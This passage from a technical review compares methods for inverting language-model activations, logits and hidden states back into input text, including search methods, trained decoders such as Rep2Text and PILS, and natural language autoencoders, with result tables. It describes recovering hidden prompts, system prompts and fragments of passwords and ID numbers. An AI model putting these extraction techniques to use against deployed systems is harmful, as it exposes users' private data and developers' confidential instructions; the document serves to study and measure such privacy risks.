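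The longest natural texts listed are 17 tokens from the children's stories and 13 from Reddit, both with the search run from 100 starting points in parallel. These are examples of successes, so they don't give a success rate at those lengths. On a separate set of texts containing private information, 15 to 24 tokens long, SODA recovered none exactly, but it placed 139 of about 20,000 private tokens correctly, including parts of passwords and identity card numbers. The model's training on simple stories probably also made these texts harder to recover, so length may not be the only cause.

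The first and last tokens were the easiest to recover, and the middle ones limited the overall success rate. The last token presumably influences the next-token prediction most directly, but Skapars and colleagues have no explanation for why the first token is easy to recover. von Strauss found a related pattern in last-token hidden states. For the prompts that are hardest to tell apart, the distance between states per differing token shrinks as the context gets longer. A wrong token in a long text can therefore leave a smaller residual, which gives a search a weaker signal.

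The number of parameters affected the difficulty of inversion less than might be expected. Skapars and colleagues tested models from 33 million to 3 billion parameters with a fixed number of steps. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, was as easy to invert as GPT-2 Small and easier than Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which is a third of its size. A plausible reason is vocabulary size. Qwen 2.5 has about 152,000 tokens, three times as many as GPT-2, so each row of Z has three times as many entries and a ten-token input has about 59,000 (3^10) times as many possible texts. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary size. Larger models still took more GPU time for the same number of steps, and each new model needed its own learning rate, decay and other settings.

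### Low residuals from the wrong text

A search that doesn't find the exact text may return text with no visible connection to it. Hu and colleagues tried to recover a hidden system prompt about loving an animal from number sequences that a model wrote when given that prompt. They scored each candidate prompt by its loss, which measures how badly it predicted the sequences. The true prompt had a loss of 0.410 and an empty prompt 0.523. GCG reached 0.470, and two methods based on continuous relaxation, PGD and GBDA, reached 0.461 and 0.452. GBDA closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the empty prompt and the true one, but all three methods produced gibberish, and none named the animal in any of 20 runs.

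Adding a penalty for improbable text made the prompts more readable, but their loss rose to 0.517 for GCG, barely better than an empty prompt, and to 0.558 for GBDA, which is worse. Hu and colleagues got much better results when the model proposed the candidate text. The gibberish prompts found without the penalty had low losses, which shows that many unrelated texts can share part of a prompt's effect on the output.

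In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the searches found unreadable prompts whose CLIP vectors were closer to the image's vector than those of the prompts that had generated it. For a picture of a friendly goblin, GCG's prompt included "goog" and "criticalrole", the name of a web series about Dungeons & Dragons. The objective is mainly at fault, because the target was the vector of an image, which no text has to match exactly. When the target is a text's own hidden state or logits, the true text has a residual of zero, so a search can reject gibberish with a higher residual.

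When a search fails, the input may have a different length from the one searched, the search may have stopped too early, or no input may produce the target. An auditor who doesn't know the length has to run a separate search for each possible length.

### Applying the method to hidden states

For the last layer, the connection between logits and hidden states is simple:

logits = U × LN(h)

Here h is the last token's hidden state at the last layer, LN is the model's final normalization, and U is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Anyone who has h and the model's weights can compute the logits and run SODA on them without modifying it. The full logits also normally determine LN(h), because U has far more rows than columns, so they omit only what normalization removes, such as the vector's overall scale. SODA's results on logits should therefore be a good guide to what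 it can do with h.

For earlier layers, the search can replace the distance between logits with the distance between hidden states, ‖h(Z) − t‖². The relaxation, decay, resets and final check all work as before, and injectivity still ensures that only the true text has a residual of zero. The success rates may differ, however. Skapars and colleagues tested only outputs and tuned SODA's settings to the distance between logits, and using a different distance changes the gradients that guide the search.

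Pooled embeddings allow the same kind of search, but Song and Raghunathan expected it to work poorly on deep models, where the optimization has many local minima and texts with similar meanings can have almost the same vector. They instead learned a linear map from the deep embedding to a shallower one, then inverted the shallower embedding. In the simplest version, the shallower embedding is the average of the text's word vectors, and the search is for a small set of words that could have produced it. An average doesn't depend on word order, so this version can recover the text's words but not their order.

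## How trained decoders turn activations into text

A trained decoder avoids this kind of search by learning in advance from many pairs of vectors and texts.

### Training on pairs of vectors and texts

*Rep2Text* decodes a single last-token hidden state with two networks. An ordinary pretrained language model writes the text, and its weights stay frozen, meaning that training doesn't change them. A much smaller network, called an adapter, converts the hidden state into vectors that the language model can take as input. To train an adapter for 16-token texts, the researchers took 640,000 passages from Wikipedia and did the following with each:

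1. Run the passage through the original model and keep the last token's hidden state t at one chosen layer.
2. Pass t through the adapter, which turns it into 16 vectors, each the size of one of the decoder's token embeddings.
3. Give these vectors to the decoder, followed by a written instruction to reveal the encoded text.
4. Compute the probability that the decoder assigns to each token of the true passage, and adjust the adapter to raise it.

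The design comes from models that answer questions about images, where an adapter converts image features in the same way. To produce k vectors e₁ to e_k, the adapter computes

z = GELU(W₁ × LN(t) + b₁)

ẽ₁, …, ẽ_k = W₂ × z + b₂, cut into k pieces

eᵢ = LN(W_s × t + gᵢ × ẽᵢ)

LN is a normalization. The term W_s × t passes the hidden state t to every position, and the learned number gᵢ sets how much the network's output changes it at position i. If the two models have hidden states of the same size, W_s leaves t unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B as both the original model and the decoder, W₁ and W₂ contain about 143 million weights, less than 2 percent of the decoder's 8 billion.

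The quantity that training reduces is the usual next-token loss. For a passage with tokens w₁ to w_T, it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ over i of log p(wᵢ | t, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the true text is "cab", and the decoder gives probability 0.5 to c, 0.8 to a after "c", and 0.25 to b after "ca". The probability of the whole text is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the loss is −log(0.1)/3, or about 0.77. Rep2Text modifies this loss by setting the target probability of the true token to about 92.5 percent instead of 100 percent, which discourages overconfidence.

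During training, the decoder always receives the true earlier tokens. When it inverts a new vector, it receives its own earlier outputs instead, so an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the text.

### Evidence from the vector and the prior

Because of injectivity, a perfect decoder would assign the true text a probability of 1. A real decoder extracts only a rough reading of the vector, which many texts could fit. Call that reading r. By Bayes' rule,

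p(x | r) = p(r | x) × p(x) / p(r)

The factor p(r | x) measures how well a text x fits the reading. The prior, p(x), is the probability of the text before anyone looks at the vector. A decoder gets its prior from the text in its original pretraining data and in the pairs of vectors and texts it trained on.

Suppose a sentence says that someone was born in Lima, and the training text mentions only three birthplaces. The table shows the probabilities that result from different strengths of evidence.

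| City | Prior | Evidence favours Lima 20 to 1 | Evidence favours Lima 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 60% | 21% | 55% |
| Leeds | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| Lima | 10% | 69% | 18% |

The decoder writes "Lima" when the evidence is strong, but "London" when it is weak, even though the vector points towards Lima. The sentence is equally fluent in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which words came from the vector.

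Rep2Text can recover the type of article but get a name or year wrong. It reconstructed a list of people called Rob James, one of them a singer, as a list of people called Mark Jones, also with a singer. It turned an article about the year 1825 in Wales into one about 1840 but got the rest of the 32-token passage right. In two other examples, it changed 1842 and 1843 to 1840. The decoder apparently had enough information to identify the type of article and the approximate period, and filled in a common name or a round year. These are only a few selected examples, so they can't show how often this happens.

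The researchers measured the vector's contribution by training another adapter on vectors paired with unrelated passages. This adapter could learn what Wikipedia passages are generally like but nothing about a particular one. Its loss was 3.08, compared with 1.33 for correct pairs, and its token F1 was 9 instead of 48. The difference in loss is 1.75 per token, or 28 over 16 tokens. The vector thus makes the true passage about e^28 (roughly a trillion) times as probable as under the prior alone, but the exact passage still typically has a probability of only about one in two billion. These figures are rough because they come from training losses, which the modified target may inflate.

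In another test, the adapter learned to reproduce each passage with its words in reverse order. Token F1 fell only from 48 to 42. Pretraining data contains very little backwards English, so this suggests that most of the recovered words came from the vector and not from the decoder's predictions of likely next words.

A single output also doesn't show how uncertain the decoder is. One way to gauge this is to draw many samples and see what they have in common. *Rep2Text* describes InversionView (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) as training a decoder to sample from the distribution of inputs for a given activation, then using those samples as the explanation. The method assumes that texts with similar meanings produce similar activations. If fifty samples are all lists of people who share a name, but the name differs each time, the decoder has probably recovered the type of page from the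 vector but not the name. Samples can also agree because of the decoder's prior. Running them through the original model and discarding those whose activations are far from the target helps to separate what came from the vector from what came from the prior.

### When the prior replaces the evidence

The same problem affects decoders that answer questions about an activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two of them, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT fine-tunes a language model on questions and answers about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without training it for the task. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, LIT answered 64 percent correctly from Llama 3's activations. A model given only the input text also scored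 64 percent. We therefore can't tell from these questions whether LIT's answers come from the original model's knowledge or its own.

To separate the two, Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the original model on their biographies. The decoders' training data did not include these people. When the invented facts followed stereotypes associated with the names, LIT identified a person's favourite board game 42 percent of the time and favourite type of music 33 percent. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 1 percent for board games and 6 percent for music. When they made up the names and the facts entirely, both decoders scored zero on every question.

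The activations contained the facts, at least in part. On a larger set of made-up people, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) picked the right answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. LIT still scored zero, even after its language model had trained on biographies from the same set. However, the probe had an easier task, because it had trained on about 2,600 labelled examples and only had to choose from up to ten answers, whereas LIT had to write the answer. The result shows that a decoder can miss information in the vector, but not how much of that information a better decoder could put into words.

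### How much text a single vector yields

The table gives Rep2Text's results for Wikipedia passages of different lengths. ROUGE-1 measures overlap in single words, much like token F1 but on a scale from 0 to 1, and ROUGE-2 measures overlap in pairs of consecutive words. GPT-4.1-mini scored how well the output preserved names and other entities, and how well it preserved the topic. Each model in the table served as both the original model and the decoder.

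| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

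Exact wording disappears much faster than the topic. The entity scores overstate recovery, since GPT-4.1-mini gave full marks to the passage that replaced Rob James with Mark Jones. The ROUGE-1 of 0.30 for the longest texts may also overstate it, because any two long English passages share many common words. The researchers ran their mismatched-pairs test only on 16-token texts, so the chance level at 256 tokens is unknown.

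Some models' hidden states were easier to decode than others'. With Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder and the best layer for each model, ROUGE-1 on 16-token texts was 0.64 for Gemma-7B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B itself. Using the same model as both source and decoder therefore gave no advantage. The easiest layers to decode were around 10 to 15 of 32 for Llama and layer 26 of 28 for Gemma.

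A larger decoder didn't help. For Mistral's layer-10 states, ROUGE-1 was 0.52 with the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.51 with Qwen-2.5-72B. Fine-tuning the decoder as well as the adapter, with 960,000 additional passages, raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.03. Training the adapter on more data brought diminishing returns, with a doubling from 320,000 to 640,000 passages raising token F1 from about 48 to 51. Recovery is evidently limited by the difficulty of extracting details from the vector, not by the decoder's skill at writing. The injectivity theorem implies that the vector contains those details.

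Using Rep2Text also requires knowing the length of the text. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each length. For 16-token passages, results improved as the adapter produced more vectors, up to 16, and got worse with 32.

### Combining several outputs

Collecting more vectors can also improve recovery. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced PILS, a decoder that recovers a hidden prompt from a model's next-token probabilities over several steps of its reply. An earlier decoder, L2T (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), used the probabilities from a single step.

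Each distribution has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which makes a series of them expensive to collect and store. PILS compresses them without losing information. If n is the normalized final hidden state and uᵢ is the row of the output matrix for token i, then the logit of token i is uᵢ · n. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, so the total cancels out when we compare two tokens:

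log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (uᵢ − uⱼ) · n

Every such difference is a linear equation in the coordinates of n. If n has D coordinates, D independent differences are enough to determine it. The differences are already a linear transformation of n, so the PILS decoder can learn to use them without solving the equations. Nazir and colleagues used 100 more tokens than the minimum, chosen at random, because some tokens have nearly dependent rows. They estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo would require about 4,600 values per step instead of 100,277, so 21 steps of PILS would require fewer values than one step of L2T.

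PILS is therefore, in effect, a decoder for final-layer hidden states. It decodes the state at the end of the prompt and the states at the tokens that the model generates afterwards. A small adapter converts each compressed vector to the right size, and T5-base, a pretrained model with separate networks for processing input and generating text, produces the prompt from the resulting sequence. Unlike Rep2Text, PILS trains its language model, T5-base, along with the adapter. The training set contained two million prompts.

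The table shows results for new prompts of the same kind, with Llama 2 Chat as the original model. O2P, another earlier decoder, uses only the text of the model's replies.

| Decoder | Input | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 1 distribution | 17.0% | 70.9 |
| L2T, tuned for Llama 2 Chat | 1 distribution | 23.4% | 75.8 |
| O2P | Reply text | 21.1% | 79.5 |
| PILS | 1 distribution | 24.3% | 72.9 |
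| PILS | 16 distributions | 40.5% | 84.2 |
| PILS, trained on 32 | 64 distributions | 51.1% | 88.9 |

Most of the gain comes from the additional steps. With one distribution, PILS does about as well as the tuned version of L2T. It also benefits from more steps than it had in training. On programming prompts from a dataset it wasn't trained on, the version trained on 16 steps recovered 23.4 percent exactly with 16 steps and 56.7 percent with 32. The version trained on 32 steps recovered 60.5 percent with 64, compared with 16.9 percent for the best earlier decoder. On conversational prompts, the gain was smaller, from 6.6 to 13.0 percent.

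The later steps help partly because models repeat or paraphrase their prompts. In one example, PILS could recover the word "afraid" from the prompt once the model wrote "fear" in its reply. Some of PILS's evidence therefore comes from tokens the model wrote after the prompt, which matters when comparing it with methods that use a single hidden state. If a model repeats its prompt readily enough, a trained decoder may be unnecessary. On the base version of Llama 2, the best of a set of handwritten prompts asking the model to reveal its input recovered 61.5 percent of the programming prompts, compared with 48.1 percent for PILS.

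System prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a chatbot, were much harder to recover. PILS reached token F1 scores of 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, and 51 and 44 after fine-tuning on 50 examples from each. The decoder is also specific to the model it was trained on. When Nazir and colleagues converted the outputs of Llama 2 13B into a form that a decoder trained on the 7B model could use, the decoder's token F1 was 47 instead of 84.

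### Describing an activation in words

Rep2Text and PILS train on the true text, but a researcher who wants to know what a model represents at some point may prefer a description to a copy of the input. Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained two networks together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A verbalizer writes a description of an activation t, and a reconstructor produces an estimate t̂ of the activation from the description alone. A more accurate estimate means the description was more useful to the reconstructor.

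The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the original model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation t came from. The verbalizer receives t in place of a token embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor reads the description and applies a learned linear map, plus a constant, to its last hidden state to obtain t̂. It learns by ordinary regression to reduce ‖t − t̂‖². The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is discrete text, which gradients can't pass through. It writes several descriptions for each activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

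The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖t − t̂‖²) / (average of ‖t − t̄‖²)

Here t̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the mean gives 0. If the average squared error is 10 for guessing the mean and 3 for the reconstructor, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both networks a warm start, training them first on guesses by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which reads short texts and writes what a language model might be attending to at the end of each. The warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point helps keep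 the language readable.

The descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, but they are under 500 tokens long, too short to reproduce many of the inputs in full. They also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the original model, 64 percent of claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about names and 24 percent of claims about details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

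Deleting a true claim from a description increases the reconstructor's error more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to judge individual claims. In a similar autoencoder that another researcher built for Qwen3-8B, of 1,000 activations, the correct one was closest to the reconstructed vector in 95.7 percent of cases. Yet the descriptions routinely got facts wrong, such as describing Sarah giving away marbles when the sentence was about Alice giving away apples.

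Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture more than surface wording. Paraphrasing them, reordering their paragraphs or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the two networks don't seem to rely on a code hidden in the exact words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited the description of an activation from the middle of a couplet, where Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", so that it referred to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation. Claude changed its rhyme to match the edit in about half of the attempts.

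The verbalizer's prior remains a concern. In one test, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on documents about a fictitious study of flaws in AI training, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, even for unrelated prompts. Such mentions are useful to an auditor looking for hidden behaviour. But the verbalizer began as a copy of that same model, so its own weights held the same knowledge, and the researchers suggest that training the autoencoder drew this knowledge out. It is therefore impossible to tell from this test whether a particular mention came from the activation or from the verbalizer.

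### An autoencoder trained on false descriptions

In August 2026, a separate group of researchers tested how much the warm start matters. They used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start, and for another they told Claude to make every statement in the descriptions it wrote false. After training, they had Claude Opus 4.8 break the autoencoders' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and score how true each claim was of the text.

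| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference in reconstruction between the two autoencoders, but the second autoencoder's claims remained almost entirely false. The training also improved the normal autoencoder's reconstruction while making its claims less accurate.

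Even when a description contains false claims, a small amount of true information may account for most of the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made other things up, and the final paragraph of a description, which covers that word, matters most for reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start used only these final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also be informative. If the verbalizer consistently writes about books on exercise when the text is a blog post about exercise, the reconstructor can learn that such a description indicates a blog post.

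Other tests by the same group fit both explanations. When every warm-start description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed that sentence within the first 12 percent of training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information. Training removes words that don't help reconstruction, but a false claim can survive if it varies predictably with the activation.

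The experiment used one small model and 20,000 documents, and even its normal autoencoder produced far less truthful descriptions than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus autoencoder had a lower FVE, about 0.61, which is further evidence that low error from a reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer does not show that a description is true.

A re-encoding check with the original model doesn't have this weakness, because that model stays fixed and can't learn to map a false text to the target activation. But re-encoding can check only a proposed input, not a description. If t came from an article about greyhounds, the sentence "this text is about greyhounds" may describe it correctly, but running that sentence through the model produces the activation of a different text. Checking a description therefore requires a learned reconstructor or other evidence, such as a comparison of its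 claims with the input.

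## Recovery accuracy on hidden states

A fair comparison would give a search and a trained decoder the same hidden states. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) came close in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, where they built both kinds of method for large models and targeted full hidden-state sequences.

### Searching over embeddings

Dong and colleagues first tried the relaxation that Song and Raghunathan had used. It gives every position a weight for every token in the vocabulary, so the search must adjust about 128,000 weights per position for Llama 3. The search recovered no tokens from second-layer states of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a smaller vocabulary.

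Their first new search, Embedding Recovery, optimizes one free vector ŵᵢ per position instead, much as ActInv does:

1. Start every vector at zero and run them all through the model's first l layers.
2. Measure the distance L between the resulting states ψ(ŵ) and the target states t.
3. Move all the vectors a small step in the direction that reduces L, and repeat, by default 50,000 times.
4. Take the vectors from the step with the lowest L, and replace each with the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it.

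The optimized vectors sometimes grow longer than any real embedding, which leads to wrong tokens in the last step. An optional penalty keeps the vectors' distribution close to that of real embeddings.

This works for early layers but fails for deep ones. If L is the squared distance, its gradient is

∇L = 2Jᵀ(ψ(ŵ) − t)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of the effects of each input number on each output number. For l layers, it is the product of l matrices, one per layer. If each layer made the gradient ten times longer, eight layers would make it 100 million times longer. Dong and colleagues measured gradients on the order of 10^12 at layer 8 of Llama-2. They attribute the search's failures in deep layers to these exploding gradients, which make the search settle in poor local minima.

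Their second search, Token Basis Selection, writes the vectors in another form:

ŵ = α × arctan(zB), with α = 5/π

The rows of B are 4,096 perpendicular directions, as many as an embedding has coordinates. They come from a singular value decomposition of the model's token embeddings, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors. The search adjusts z, the weights on these directions. The arctangent keeps each coordinate of ŵ between −2.5 and 2.5. It also multiplies the gradient by α/(1 + u²), where u is the matching coordinate of zB. This factor falls from 1.6 when u is 0 to 0.016 when u is 10, so it damps the gradient for coordinates far from zero. Gradients stayed about as small in deep layers as in shallow ones.

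Dong and colleagues also attribute the stability to the smaller number of variables, 4,096 per position instead of 128,000. That explains the advantage over the token-weight search, but not over Embedding Recovery, which also has 4,096 variables per position. Multiplying a gradient by a matrix of perpendicular unit vectors doesn't change the gradient's length. The arctangent therefore probably accounts for most of the stability.

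The choice of basis still affects recovery accuracy. In a test on counselling prompts with Llama-3-8B, switching from one perpendicular basis to another raised token F1 from 79 to 95. Both bases can express the same vectors, but the optimizer scales its step separately for each weight, so it follows a different path in each basis.

### Accuracy by depth

The main test used 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens from Instruction-2M, a large collection of instructions for chatbots. The original model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers.

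| Search | Layer | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token weights | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| Token Basis Selection | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Token Basis Selection | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| Token Basis Selection | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Token Basis Selection | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Between layers 2 and 8, Embedding Recovery's token F1 barely changes, but its exact match drops sharply. At layer 8 it still recovers most of the words, but nearly every recovered prompt contains a few wrong tokens. In one case it returned "två017" for "2/2/2017". By layer 16 it fails almost completely, with a token F1 of 7.6 on a sample of 200 prompts.

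Dong and colleagues suggest that deep layers hold fewer features of the input text. Their comparison with L2T, the decoder that uses a single next-token distribution, suggests instead that the search failed to extract information that was present at layer 32. L2T recovered 25.4 percent of the same 479 prompts exactly, while the search at layer 32 recovered only 4.0 percent. The model computes L2T's input distribution from one of the layer-32 states, so the search had access to all the information L2T received and more. L2T did, however, have the advantage of training on prompts from the same collection.

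The results for layers 16 and 24 also suggest that the problem is in the optimization. Token F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. The search at layer 16 stopped improving after 20,000 steps, while the search at layer 24 improved until about 30,000. Dong and colleagues could not explain the difference, and a lower learning rate did not help at layer 16.

### The T5 decoder

When the attacker lacks the model's weights, Dong and colleagues treat inversion as translation from hidden states into text. Their decoder is T5-base, which PILS also uses. Like the adapter in PILS, a projection module converts each hidden state into a vector that T5 can take as input. Adding this module improved token F1 by 33 percent in a test on GPT-2's middle layer.

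This decoder was trained on Instruction-2M, using middle-layer states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On new prompts from the same collection, averaging 26 tokens, it recovered 61.4 percent exactly, with a token F1 of 96.9. On a second collection, averaging 89 tokens, exact match fell to 13 percent and token F1 to 66. On a third, averaging 177 tokens, exact match was zero and token F1 was 73. Length can't be the only cause of the drop in F1, since F1 was higher on the third collection than on the second. Both collections also differ from the training text.

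### Long prompts

Dong and colleagues tested Token Basis Selection on long inputs by inverting states from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the 25 longest prompts in each of four collections. With the best settings, token F1 was about 97 or 98 on the two medical collections and 92 and 95 on the two coding collections. It was 86.9 on the longest prompt, a medical question of 4,112 tokens.

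The search recovered none of these prompts exactly, which is unsurprising, since even a low error rate per token spoils most long texts.

The Qwen models were easier to invert than Llama. From Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the same search exactly recovered 64 percent of the 50 longest coding prompts on one collection and 50 percent on the other. On the first collection, it recovered 13 percent from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Dong and colleagues suspect the cause is a learned constant that the Qwen models' attention layers add and Llama's lack. They did not test this because it would require pretraining a version of Llama with the same constant.

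For long texts, the T5 decoder was trained on NoRobots, a set of about 9,500 varied instructions. With the 8-billion-parameter models, the decoder did best when training texts were cut off at 256 tokens, and a limit of 1,024 gave worse results even on long prompts. With Llama-3.3-70B, the best limit was 512.

Dong and colleagues report results for both methods on Mentalhealth, a collection of questions to counsellors. These come closest to a direct comparison within their study:

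| Original model | Token Basis Selection, token F1 | T5 decoder, token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.9 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.3 | 90.8 |

The search is clearly more accurate on the smaller model. On the larger one, the difference is well within the search's standard error of about 5 points. The search also used a higher learning rate on the larger model than the one that worked best on the smaller model, and at least one of its runs there diverged. Apparently, the search was tested on the 25 longest prompts in the collection and the decoder on the 100 longest.

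### Stray tokens and missing sentences

The searches replace some words with tokens from other languages, such as Russian or Korean, or with odd symbols. The decoder produces fluent text but can leave out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of the text.

Token F1 does not capture this difference. If a search recovers 90 tokens of a 100-token text and replaces the other ten with stray tokens, precision and recall are both 90 percent, and token F1 is 90. If a decoder omits one sentence of 18 tokens and gets everything else right, precision is 100 percent and recall is 82 percent, so token F1 is also about 90. The meaning of the search's text is mostly clear despite the stray tokens, while the decoder's text reads fluently but may be missing the most important fact.

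The difference follows from how the methods produce text. The searches assign exactly one token to each hidden state, so they can't skip a sentence, and a wrong token doesn't shift the ones after it. The number of states doesn't fix the length of T5's output, so T5 can omit text. Because the target has one state per token, a reader can tell from the number of states that the output is too short, but not what is missing.

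Stray tokens can also appear in important words. In the 4,112-token prompt, the search recovered the patient's diagnosis and dosage but garbled the name of the drug. Other errors are close to the correct word. In a 384-token prompt, the search returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend". The optimized vector was closest to the embedding of "boyfriend", and "friend" was third closest.

### Why the published scores don't give a ranking

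Dong and colleagues say that their decoder performs even better than their search on short prompts from its training collection. The scores behind this statement come from different experiments:

| | Token Basis Selection | T5 decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 31.7% | 61.4% |
| Original model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Layer | 16 of 32 | Middle layer |
| Test prompts | 479, at most 63 tokens | Average of 26 tokens |
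| What the attacker needs | The model's weights | States for many similar texts |

Several of these differences can change a score by more than the 30-percentage-point gap. Exact match for the searches fell by 49 points from layer 2 to layer 32. On long coding prompts, changing the original model from Llama-3 to Qwen2.5-Coder raised exact match from zero to 50 or 64 percent.

Recovery accuracy can also depend strongly on the test text. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, a simple decoder that linearly maps GPT-2's layer-6 states to token embeddings recovered 63 percent of tokens from Wikipedia passages, 65 percent from source code and all of them from clinical notes generated from templates. The results partly reflect how predictable each type of text is. Always guessing the most common token would get 20 percent of the code right but less than 3 percent of the Wikipedia text.

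Search scores also depend heavily on tuning. When Dong and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005, Token Basis Selection's token F1 on one set of coding prompts fell from 76 to 50. Cosine distance worked better than squared error on long prompts for Llama-3. ActInv, which resembles Embedding Recovery, also uses cosine distance. Fan and colleagues report high scores for it in the first few layers, where Embedding Recovery works best too, so these scores are weak evidence of its accuracy on deep layers.

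The methods also need different access to the model, which can settle the choice between them before accuracy does.

### How SIPIT can recover every prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues report perfect recovery for SIPIT, while Dong and colleagues' searches, Embedding Recovery and Token Basis Selection, score much lower. These results are compatible because SIPIT checks each candidate token against the observed state, whereas Dong and colleagues' searches choose the nearest token at every position without checking the result. In the "boyfriend" example, testing the three nearest tokens after the correct prefix would have identified "friend".

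Słowikowski and Majewski found the same pattern in GPT-2. At the first wrong token in each failed recovery from a batch of 2,000 prompts, the true token was usually near the top of the list of nearest tokens.

SIPIT's prompts were also shorter, at least for large models. On Llama-3.1-8B they had only ten tokens, so small error rates mattered less. A search that recovers 73 percent of ten-token prompts would recover about 14 percent of 63-token prompts at the same accuracy per token. But length is probably the less important reason. Thomas and colleagues' search also tests real tokens at every position, and it recovered nearly all prompts of up to 50 tokens from a Llama model of the same size.

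### Tests on identical targets

At least two later studies tested search and trained decoders on the same targets. *LLM-Attack Suite* used 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens and ten copies of GPT-2, each fine-tuned separately. The decoder was a small recurrent network trained on public text and the public version of GPT-2. The search method was SIPIT, with a limit of 128 steps per token. It ran once with the public weights, which differ slightly from those that produced the targets, and once with the exact fine-tuned weights.

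| Layer | Decoder | SIPIT, public weights | SIPIT, exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.9% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 91.7% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

These figures are shares of tokens recovered, and SIPIT's is the highest in every case. The gap is larger for whole passages. If errors were independent, a method with 91.7 percent token accuracy would recover about 6 percent of 32-token passages without an error, and one with 95.3 percent would recover about 21 percent.

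This is the most direct evidence that search is more accurate on full hidden-state sequences, but it comes from one small model, short passages and a simple decoder. The methods also used different amounts of compute, and *LLM-Attack Suite* does not present the results as a ranking at equal compute. A decoder as large as T5, trained on more text, might have matched search's accuracy.

When the target is a single vector, however, the trained decoder does better than search. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, called a MAEM, to write text whose activations point in the same direction as a given vector. Training rewarded the MAEM for high cosine similarity. The paper compared it with GCG and with EPO, a related search that also favours fluent text, on the same 64 hidden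 states. The best of eight MAEM texts averaged a similarity of 0.81 to the target, compared with 0.39 for GCG and 0.40 for EPO. A single MAEM text averaged 0.75, so the advantage doesn't depend on having eight attempts.

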